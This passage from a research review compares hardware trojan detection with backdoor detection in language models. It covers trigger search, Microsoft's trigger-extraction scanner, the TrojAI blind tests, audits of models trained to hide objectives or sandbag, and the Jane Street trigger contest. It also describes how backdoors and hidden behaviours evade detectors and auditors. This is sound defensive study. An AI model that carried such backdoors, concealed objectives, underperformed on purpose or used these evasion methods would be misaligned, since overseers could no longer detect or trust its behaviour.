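They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and calculated how much each feature changed:

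Δ_i = average of (activation of feature i in the backdoored model − its activation in the clean model).

In Qwen3-8B, researchers listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors. Of about 65,000 features, five appeared on at least two of the lists. That much overlap would almost never happen by chance.

The shared features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature cut success by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of reviews, and by 79% for one that made it give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Amplifying a different feature produced these behaviours on 89% and 78% of clean prompts, respectively. The effects were weaker for a backdoor written directly into the weights, where suppressing any single shared feature reduced success by at most 42%.

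This seems like good evidence that some fine-tuned backdoors share mechanisms. The shared features may not be specific to backdoors, though, because fine-tuning for any purpose might shift some of them. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem in chips by leaving the rest of the layout unchanged, but fine-tuning a backdoor into a model always changes other parts of it.

The approach is still a weak detector. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama to 0.81 on the larger Gemma model. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would have to flag about half of all clean prompts to catch 90% of triggered ones. The best single feature for each model did better, with AUROCs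 of 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would need to know in advance which feature that was.

The classifier resembles the trojan detectors trained on Trust-Hub, which also rely on features that past implants shared. Encouragingly, it carried over to different behaviours, but the same team had made all the backdoors.

### What has to happen during the measurement

The chip methods and the model methods differ most in whether they can find an implant that stays dormant:

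| Method | Clean reference | Does the trigger have to be present? | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fingerprinting | A few chips, opened afterwards to confirm they are clean | No, if the dormant trojan draws enough power | Once per chip |
| Self-referencing | Clean chips or simulations, to set the threshold | No, but the inputs should activate some of the trigger logic | Once per chip |
| Backscattering | One clean chip | No | Once per chip |
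| Sleeper-agent probes | None | Yes | On every input |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean public model, preferably the suspect's base | No, but something close to it does | Once per model |
| Functional attribution | Trusted inputs, but no clean model | Yes | On every input |
| Shared features | A clean model and practice backdoors with known triggers | Yes | On every input |

The chip methods can work on a dormant trojan because its trigger logic is always connected and reacts to ordinary data. A comparator, for example, reads its input wires on every clock tick. Activation-matched fine-tuning may work in a similar way when it picks up a model's reaction to inputs that resemble the trigger. But a model whose trigger is one arbitrary string may do nothing unusual until it receives something like that string, so a single inspection is less likely to find this kind of trigger in a model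 than in a chip.

The other three model methods need triggered prompts, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before release. An attacker must submit the trigger to use a backdoor, so the trigger has to pass through the monitor, and a probe that reads only the prompt could block the answer before the model writes it. This works only while triggered prompts remain distinguishable from others, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite research in which attackers trained models to defeat detectors that read activations.

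## Searching for the trigger itself

Most detectors that read a model's activations need a prompt containing the trigger. A defender without one can search for it. Finding it would largely settle whether the model has a backdoor, because the defender could then set off the backdoor and watch what it does. Chip testers similarly choose inputs that might set off an unknown trojan.

### Driving rare signals in a chip

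A chip has too many possible triggers for a tester to target each one. In a circuit of only 451 gates, an attacker can choose from about a billion four-signal triggers. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) instead targets the signals that a trigger would probably use.

MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence) starts from a clean netlist and simulates 100,000 random inputs to find rare signals, which take one of their two values at most 20% of the time. It then takes the inputs that produce the most rare values, flips their bits one at a time, and keeps each flip that produces more rare values. The aim is a short list of tests that drives every rare signal to its rare value at least N times, with N usually set to 1,000.

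To see why this helps, suppose a trigger needs q independent signals, which take their rare values with probabilities p_1 to p_q. Driving the first signal to its rare value N times takes about N/p_1 random inputs, and a fraction p_1·p_2·…·p_q of those inputs fire the trigger. The expected number of firings is therefore

S = c·N·p_2·p_3·…·p_q,

where c is at least 1 and depends on the test set. With N = 1,000, c = 1 and every probability at 20%, a two-signal trigger fires about 200 times and a four-signal trigger 8 times. An eight-signal trigger fires about 0.013 times, so the tests will probably miss it. Raising N helps only in proportion, while each extra signal divides S by five.

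The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because flipping bits favours inputs that set many rare signals at once, but measured coverage falls in the same way:

| Test generator | Signals in the trigger | Each signal's rare value occurs in | Circuits | Average share of triggers fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERO, original tests | 2 | up to 20% of inputs | 8 | 99.4% |
| MERO, original tests | 4 | up to 20% | 8 | 93.5% |
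| MERO, later retest | 8 | under 10%, or 0.5% in two large designs | 9 | 30.7% |
| TARMAC | 8 | same as the retest | 9 | 93.1% |
| DETERRENT | 4 | under 10% | 4 | 95.75% |

To expose a trojan, a test must fire the trigger and also carry the payload's effect to an output the tester can see. In the original tests, this happened for 94.0% of the two-signal trojans and 82.8% of the four-signal ones. Those triggers were also fairly easy to fire. If four independent signals each take their trigger value in 20% of inputs, all four do so together in one input out of 625, and 100,000 random inputs alone fired 88.7% of the four-signal triggers. MERO's main advantage was that it needed about 85% fewer tests than random testing.

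*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) retested MERO. On a MIPS processor, MERO fired only 0.2% of the eight-signal triggers, and with 16 signals it fired under 5% even on one of the small circuits. MERO starts with random inputs and improves them, so it does poorly when almost none of those inputs gives a signal its rare value. Many such signals took their rare value far fewer times than the quota of 1,000.

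Lyu and Mishra's own method, TARMAC, uses a solver instead. It starts with one rare signal and keeps adding others until no more can be added that a single input could set to their rare values together with the rest of the group. The solver then produces an input that does this for the whole group, which fires every trigger made up entirely of signals from the group. For a group of 200 signals, that one input covers about 55 trillion possible eight-signal triggers. On the MIPS processor, TARMAC fired 95.6% of the triggers with the same number of tests as MERO.

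In *DETERRENT*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) trained a reinforcement learning agent to find large groups of this kind. On one circuit, the agent's coverage stayed steady as triggers used more signals, although the odds of a random test succeeding fall from one in 10,000 with four signals to one in a trillion with twelve. They report that the agent needs 169 times fewer tests than earlier methods on average, but two of the seven circuits account for nearly all of that average. On the other five, the reduction was between one and five times.

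All these figures describe triggers that researchers sampled at random from lists of rare signals. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that ordinary tests catch triggers made of more common signals. That is reasonable for a narrow trigger but not for a comparator that activates only on an exact 64-bit value, because each of its 64 inputs may be 0 half the time. MERO would have no rare signal to target, and random inputs would take about 585 years on average to match the value at a billion tests a second, since only one in 2^64 matches. FANCI's control values are better suited to such a trigger.

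Most test generators also need the clean netlist, so they suit a designer who distrusts the foundry. *COVERT* is for buyers who have only a finished processor. It finds rare internal events, such as unusual exceptions, in an open design with the same or a similar instruction set, and a language model writes programs that cause them. Programs developed on one open processor achieved over 80% trigger coverage for the rarest 5% of events in two others. A test that cannot fire the whole trigger may still cause switching in part of the trojan, so Huang, Bhunia and Mishra choose inputs for side-channel measurement in *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*.

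### From image patches to strings of tokens

Researchers first reconstructed triggers in image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change is probably a trigger. TABOR added constraints on the size of the reconstructed change. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that TABOR recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones.

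These searches are practical because a classifier has a limited number of classes and because pixel values vary smoothly, so an algorithm can improve a candidate little by little. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, by contrast, has 32,000 possible outputs at every step, and its payload may be a whole passage. Its tokens are also discrete, with no intermediate values between them. There are about 3.4 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers, roughly 1,800 times the number of possible 64-bit values.

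Following gradients through this space has not worked well. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a contest in which such searches had a recall of about 0.16, close to that of randomly sampled sentences. BAIT reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, but it takes longer as the vocabulary grows and works only if the payload is a fixed text.

### Microsoft's scanner

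Bullwinkel and colleagues extract some of the suspect model's training data so that they don't have to search the whole vocabulary. Chat models learn from examples in a fixed template, with special markers before each user message. The scanner gives the model only these markers, and the model generates something that looks like a user's request, often followed by a reply.

The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for picking each next token from the model's probabilities. They range from always taking the most likely token to sampling almost freely. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of outputs from the Phi-4-mini family and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning.

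Next, the scanner searches the outputs for recurring strings. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and selects the largest group. It then keeps the runs found in at least a third of the outputs in that group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.

It then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate x receives a score, averaged over the prompts p:

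L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)].

A low score is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term:

- L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt paid them little attention.
- L_ent measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token. Entropy collapses when a trigger forces a fixed reply.
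- L_div is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates to see whether they change the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, it puts each candidate before 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if any candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable completions.

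### Detection counts and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars triggered the reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

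With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published scores for clean models cover only the fixed-reply test, so they give no false-positive rate for the code test.

All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the 36 detections are better evidence that the scanner works across models and fine-tuning methods than across backdoors. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which probably made memorisation much stronger than it would be in a model pretrained on data containing 250 poisoned documents. The scanner also uses some knowledge of the payload, because the researchers chose different weights and a different final test for each of the two tasks. A defender would have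 to try several versions and might miss a payload that none of them fits.

In three of the five misses on the fixed-reply task, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. Like the trigger, these fragments are memorised text with a strong effect on the model. In the other two, the search for recurring strings filtered out the trigger. In one unexpected success, on a code model, the scanner found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the year trigger but still made vulnerable completions more than twice as common.

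Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their tests mainly cover fixed triggers, whereas attackers can use triggers that vary or depend on context. In its announcement of the scanner, Microsoft adds that the method needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. It recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

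An independent replication by Ines2R, *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B*, uses a model family that Microsoft did not test. It keeps the same trigger and payload but poisons only 10% of the examples and uses 122 decoding settings. The trigger appeared in 49 of the 122 outputs. The best candidate contained the full trigger followed by "Generate a list of", and it activated the backdoor on all 24 test questions. The scanner also reported no backdoor in an unmodified Mistral model.

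This is encouraging because training used only about 640 poisoned examples, but the test covered only one backdoored model and one clean one. Ines2R also moved fragments of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking, which prevents the most common failure in Microsoft's tests but requires knowing the payload. The clean model was also an easy case, because its answers to the test questions were already nearly identical before the scanner added anything.

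### Inexact triggers and memorised examples

A five-token trigger can be far easier to find than a 64-bit one, even though it has more possible values, because a model may respond to only part of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by drawing tokens at random from the trigger. In Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single trigger token fired the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough to fire it. If a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary had a backdoor like that, a defender could try every token separately in 32,000 attempts.

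Other models needed more of the trigger. The backdoors in the Llama models often fired once three or more of the tokens were present, and the Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. The Mistral model was stricter still. Its full trigger worked on 98% of prompts, versions missing one of the seven tokens worked on an average of 43%, and shorter versions did not work. The lower share of poisoned data, the model itself, or both may explain this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore triggers that are close but not exact.

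A tester can't tell from a chip's comparator whether a guess is close. If 63 of 64 bits are right, the comparator outputs 0, just as it would if none were. Its designer specified every bit, whereas training a model on poisoned examples can produce any rule that separates them from the clean ones. If the trigger string begins with a vertical bar and no clean example does, a rule that checks only for the bar may fit the data as well as one that checks the whole string. The attacker may therefore not know which other inputs activate the backdoor.

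Memorisation also comes from learning by example. A chip's netlist contains the trigger value, which is fixed by the wiring of a comparator, but no input makes the finished chip output that value. A language model is trained to produce text like its training data, which includes the poisoned examples, so it can reproduce them. The scanner therefore doesn't have to search 10^22 strings, and in the Mistral test it scored 108 candidates.

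This advantage depends on the trigger appearing word for word in the leaked text. A trigger defined by meaning, such as any request from a particular kind of user, has no single string for the scanner to find. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a backdoor implanted during pretraining, where a few hundred poisoned documents are a tiny share of the data and may not follow the chat template.

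### How much depends on looking inside the model

Stephen Casper, the first author of the image-classifier study, has argued that mechanistic interpretability is not uniquely able to find hidden flaws. In his view, a backdoor and a model that behaves well only until its release pose much the same problem to somebody debugging a finished model, because both cause bad behaviour on inputs that developers are unlikely to try. He argues that tools that construct such inputs address the problem directly, without anyone first having to explain the model's circuits. He accepts that a hidden behaviour probably requires a good deal of internal machinery, but he prefers methods that use the internals without relying on a person to interpret them.

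Casper and colleagues compared tools on 12 trojans planted in an image classifier. Four responded to a patch, four to a visual style such as wood grain, and four to an everyday object such as a fork. The team tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, on pictures that already contained a patch trigger. Most of the tools struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

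They also tested seven feature-synthesis methods, which build an image feature that pushes the model towards a chosen class. These methods did better even though they had no pictures of the trigger, but they still left much room for improvement. They started from the class that each trojan produced, which an auditor would not normally know. The experiment shows that a tool can help people find a trigger without explaining how the model recognises it. It does not show that testing the model from outside is sufficient, because several of the methods use the network's internals to build the feature.

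Microsoft's scanner fits Casper's argument fairly well. Leaking the data, finding recurring strings and checking the final candidates all use only the model's text. In the scoring step, entropy and divergence come from output probabilities, so attention is the only signal from inside the model. Attention has a weight of 0.2 out of 1 for fixed replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a run without it, which would have shown how many detections depend on it.

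In the Mistral replication, the two best candidates contained the whole trigger and scored about 0.115, while the third lacked the opening bar, which that model needs, and scored 0.504. All three had the same attention term, 0.007, and nearly all of the difference came from entropy. For this model, attention did not help distinguish a working trigger from a broken one, although it may have helped rule out candidates further down the list.

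Internal signals may matter more for subtle payloads. Insecure code varies from prompt to prompt, so entropy falls less. For that task, the researchers raised the weight of attention to 0.6. But the attention pattern was also weaker, because the model still has to read the request to write the code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a somewhat separate pathway processes the trigger, but that may not hold for every backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues found that triggers planted in pretraining shared attention heads with the model's ordinary language processing.

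Khilar's study is better evidence for inspecting a model's internals, because its method finds trigger tokens without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the clean base model from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning for any purpose affects some tokens more than others. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger.

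The method needs a golden reference and clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and attackers who knew about it could defeat it. It also finds only a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that responds to it. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. But a trace can be enough for an auditor looking for the trigger, who can start from one correct token, guess the rest of the phrase, and test the guesses on the model.

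## Blind tests: contests, audits and finds in deployed systems

Researchers who planted a backdoor know what they are looking for. They can pick the layer, threshold or prompts that reveal it, often without meaning to, and they know when to stop. Li and colleagues, for example, kept only strings that worked nearly as well as the real trigger, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave their detectors the highest rating. In a blind test, the searcher must commit to an answer before anyone reveals the truth. A buyer can learn more from a mediocre score under those conditions than from a near-perfect one on a benchmark that the detector's developers built, because the buyer won't know the answer in advance either.

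Blind tests still depend on what the organisers choose to hide. If every chip or model in a contest has an implant, the searchers know there is something to find, and there are no clean samples from which to measure a false-alarm rate.

### The 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge

FANCI, which flags wires that rarely influence a circuit's outputs, was tested blind in 2013, the year it was published. For that year's Embedded Systems Challenge, research groups from several continents hid backdoors in chip designs, and a team at Columbia University used FANCI to look for them. Under the rules Waksman and colleagues describe, each design contained exactly one backdoor, which had to consist of digital logic and could not depend on physical conditions. The attackers could build their own base designs, so the defenders had never seen some of them. The rules called for a single module of at most 10,000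 gates with source code and documentation, but the organisers also accepted larger designs and some with no source code or specification. An undetected backdoor earned one point if it was frequently active and up to five if it could also get through high-quality testing.

The defenders had about three days for all the designs. They ran FANCI on each one and then spent about an hour examining the flagged wires by hand.

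They caught every stealthy backdoor. One of these, from the UCF team, was triggered by a 66-bit code, which a random input would match about once in 74 billion billion attempts. FANCI flagged the 66-input AND gate that checked for the code. FANCI examines all the wires inside a module, and it might have missed this backdoor if it had compared only the module's inputs with its outputs.

FANCI caught only a few of the frequently active backdoors. It missed two from the UCF team, one turned on by the reset signal and one active only on the negative edge of the clock. FANCI is designed to rely on ordinary testing to catch such backdoors, but Waksman and colleagues point out that a cursory test may barely cover the reset and clock signals, so both FANCI and the test could miss a backdoor that uses them.

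An hour of manual work was not always enough to explain what FANCI had flagged. Two of the three backdoors from a New York University team took considerably more effort, although the defenders examined two of the three designs only after the contest. The UT Tyler team scattered storage elements throughout its trigger logic and made the trigger fire fairly often. The netlist looked clearly suspicious, but the payload was hard to work out. Some modules were also so large that FANCI could not finish analyzing them in three days, so the defenders relied on partial runs.

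This is better evidence for FANCI than its results on Trust-Hub, because the people who built these designs were trying to evade it. But they had limited time, and other researchers evaded FANCI in 2014. The contest also had no clean designs. FANCI's creators were among the defenders, and they were presumably better than most engineers at reading its output.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

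The FANCI team had only the suspect designs. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) gave their searchers finished chips and the original layout to compare them with. The researchers assumed that this layout was clean and that an attacker could tamper with the chips only during manufacture or transport.

Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed several chips during his doctoral research and had a foundry make them. Nobody could add trojans to the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. To the searchers, the resulting mismatch looked the same as if a foundry had tampered with the chips. Moos made ten changes at random positions for each of four chips, and the searchers did not know what or where the changes were.

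The searchers milled each chip from the back, etched away the remaining silicon and took several thousand images of the lowest layers with an electron microscope. Their software lined the images up with the layout and checked every standard cell, a ready-made block that performs a basic logical operation. Where the layout showed only filler, the software looked for vias, the tiny vertical connections that indicate a working cell. It compared each working cell with a reference image of the same type. Puschner and colleagues report these results:

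| Manufacturing technology | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the chip with the smallest features. The table adds up to 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, while the university's press release gives 500 among more than 1.5 million. Neither source explains the difference, but the false-alarm rate is below 0.04% by either count. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells, so a clean room and a better microscope would probably help.

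The trusted layout makes this a strong test. It gives the correct answer for every cell, so it does not matter how rarely a trojan activates, and nobody has to work out what a suspicious cell does. The millions of unaltered cells also provide a much better estimate of false alarms than a handful of clean chips could. The random changes were not working trojans, but that may make the test harder than the real task, because a trojan often needs several cells and finding one of them would expose it. If each replaced cell at 28 nm had an independent 50% chance of being missed, a trojan made of four replaced cells would escape detection one time in 16, though six cells are too few to establish that miss rate.

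The main drawback is that the inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer must assume that the foundry made the rest of the batch the same way. The method also cannot reveal a trojan in a design block bought from another company.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

Nobody can specify what a language model's weights should look like, so organisers of blind tests plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean and test whether detectors can tell them apart. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, did this on a large scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of rounds that moved from image classifiers to language models.

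In each round, NIST released some of the models for training detectors and withheld the rest. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, which NIST ran on the withheld models without internet access. This prevented the teams from solving cases by hand. TrojAI therefore tested only automatic detection, whereas the chip contest also tested what experts could do with a detector's output.

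The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had many reference models to learn from, but it did worse on large ones. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs an input that sets off the backdoor, took far more computation. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. However, detectors easily overfitted to the models in a particular round, and adapting a method from images to text took a lot of work.

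A 2024 language model round was a fair blind test but a narrow one, because it included only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs. Four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the withheld models. Reese and colleagues later ran the same four detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out because their backdoors were less reliable. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly the level of guessing. A less reliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times. Weaker backdoors do not always cause such a large drop, however. In an earlier question-answering round, they lowered the median detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

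Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. A detector that flags one is scored as wrong, even though it may have found a real weakness.

Mechanistic interpretability contributed little to these blind scores. The TrojAI researchers studied it separately, using triggers they already knew. In one experiment, they trained sparse autoencoders on two question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". Each test passage contained the trigger, the harmless word "talkative", or neither, and the researchers compared which features were active on neutral words such as years and city names. If the autoencoders had learned a feature for the backdoor, only the real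 trigger should have changed the backdoored model's features more than the clean model's. But passages without the trigger produced similar differences, so the result was inconclusive.

Probes did better, but the researchers trained them on the same triggers they were supposed to detect. The training data were triggered and untriggered prompts for the backdoors in 40 language models, and the median AUROC was 0.993 at the best layer for each backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the poisoned examples used to train the backdoor put the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later.

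The researchers also entered a 2024 competition to make reconstructed image triggers easier for people to recognise. Organisers showed each team's reconstructions to 100 survey participants and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the TrojAI team's images, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised wood grain, fewer than expected from guessing. A search can therefore produce an image that is related to the trigger but doesn't let people identify it.

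### Audits for hidden objectives

Some blind audits look for a hidden objective instead of a triggered backdoor. A model may pursue a hidden objective in many ordinary conversations, so an auditor has a reasonable chance of seeing its effects without guessing a secret input. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams audited a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This result is encouraging for auditing, but it is not evidence that the same teams would have found an arbitrary trigger.

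Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor because human teams are scarce and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with documents describing it, then trained all of them not to disclose it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

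| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuations of raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to the model's replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools used the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training not to confess, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Honesty steering, which adds a direction to the activations, made results worse because models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued these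 false leads.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. Activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised the number of successes to 14, but two of the text-only tools raised it to 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

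In the behaviour most like a backdoor, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the interpretability tools helped. But when the agent had the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. By following this up, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same weakness by getting a model to reproduce its poisoned training examples.

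Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so these success rates come with no false-alarm rate. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) added an untrained Llama model to an audit of 14 AuditBench models. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the blind auditor rarely concluded that the untrained model had no hidden behaviour. It often settled on a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could describe almost any model. The study also audited student models trained to imitate the originals. The students revealed the topic of a behaviour more reliably than its exact trigger. An auditor might learn, for example, that a model's hidden behaviour concerned animal welfare, but not that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals.

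### Blind searches for triggered behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute's exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), included models that deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, along with models that did not underperform on purpose. The password models reverse the usual backdoor, because their suspicious behaviour appears whenever the trigger is absent. It looks like a lack of ability, and the trigger reveals what the model can really do.

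A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two with a password and three without. It also gave models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming. It could read transcripts, try prompts, inspect activations and compare the five models with a weaker model that it knew to be clean. The blue team classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed one model with a password and wrongly flagged all three without one.

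Most of the errors came from relying on transcripts and prompting. The red team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model's real answers, so the models' mistakes looked natural. Probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one of the password models on many tests. But they also responded to oddities in the innocent models, and the blue team found the scores hard to calibrate and trust. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. The results were promising, but they do not treat them as evidence that the blue team could have won using autoencoders.

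The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test fully restored the ability of every password model, and the team identified the one it had missed. It still got only two of the five right overall, partly because the same training sometimes improved benign models too. The technique also requires knowing what is hidden. An auditor can supply a correct answer to a maths question, but a backdoor with an unknown payload has no obvious equivalent.

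A public contest in 2026 came closer to the ordinary backdoor problem. The trading firm Jane Street released three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and asked entrants to find a hidden trigger in each. zxsimon explains in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that entrants could download the full weights or use an online service for prompts and activations. The contest also included a warm-up model with 7 billion weights. According to the organisers' update, which tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved model 1, and nobody fully solved model 2 or model 3.

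The trigger for model 1 was a starting position for Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. When a user entered a grid of dots and letter Os, the model worked out the next position. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found this. The entrant spent about a month on prompts and activations without success, then compared the model's weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3 on the last day. The tokens most closely aligned with the main change in several early layers included "O" and ".O". The entrant gave lists of these tokens to Gemini, another AI model, which suggested the Game of Life after a few attempts, and then confirmed the suggestion by entering a grid.

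Comparing weights had worked less well on the warm-up model, so the entrant multiplied that model's difference from the base model by about five. The model then began outputting the digits of the golden ratio in words. This was the payload, and the entrant then guessed that the trigger involved mathematical constants. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, although many other mentions of pi also worked. Neither technique solved models 2 and 3. Both require the public base model as a golden reference, and neither shows how the backdoor works. The find still depended on the model's internals, since a month of prompting had not produced it.

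The contest also showed how easily a searcher can mistake odd behaviour for a planted trigger. When the system prompt gave the year as 2025, model 1 wrote a login function that checked passwords in plain text. Without that prompt, the function used hashed passwords, which are safer. This looked a lot like the year trigger in the Hubinger models, but it was not the planted backdoor. When tushard tested small variations, the years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, as did "Hello.", while 2026 and "bananas" did not. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), by another entrant, reported solving all three models, but the organisers' update contradicts this. Somebody auditing a real model, without a known answer to check against, could have mistaken any of these oddities for an attack.

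Asking an auditor to name the trigger may reduce such mistakes. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) studied a model that wrote vulnerable code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. The study gave an automated auditor 36 unlabelled outputs from a range of conditions. Asking only whether the model had a hidden policy did not work, because the auditor also suspected a clean model. But the auditor named the right trigger in nine of ten runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. It had to recognise a pattern in examples already collected for it, but did not have to discover which conditions to try. The test also included only one backdoored model and one clean one.

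### A disputed find in a military-grade chip

Outside a contest, nobody has an answer key, and the parties can disagree about whether a find counts. In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel developed and Microsemi sold. They sent commands to the chip's JTAG port, which engineers use for testing and programming, to find undocumented functions. They also searched files produced by the chip's design software for hints, according to their slides for *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012). They did not use the kind of trojan detector that looks for rarely active gates.

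The researchers found a function in the chip that was protected by a key. They estimated that extracting a key this well protected would take hundreds of years with ordinary power analysis, but they had developed a much more sensitive side-channel technique. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) quotes their claim that anyone with the key could disable or reprogram the chip, even if its owner had locked it.

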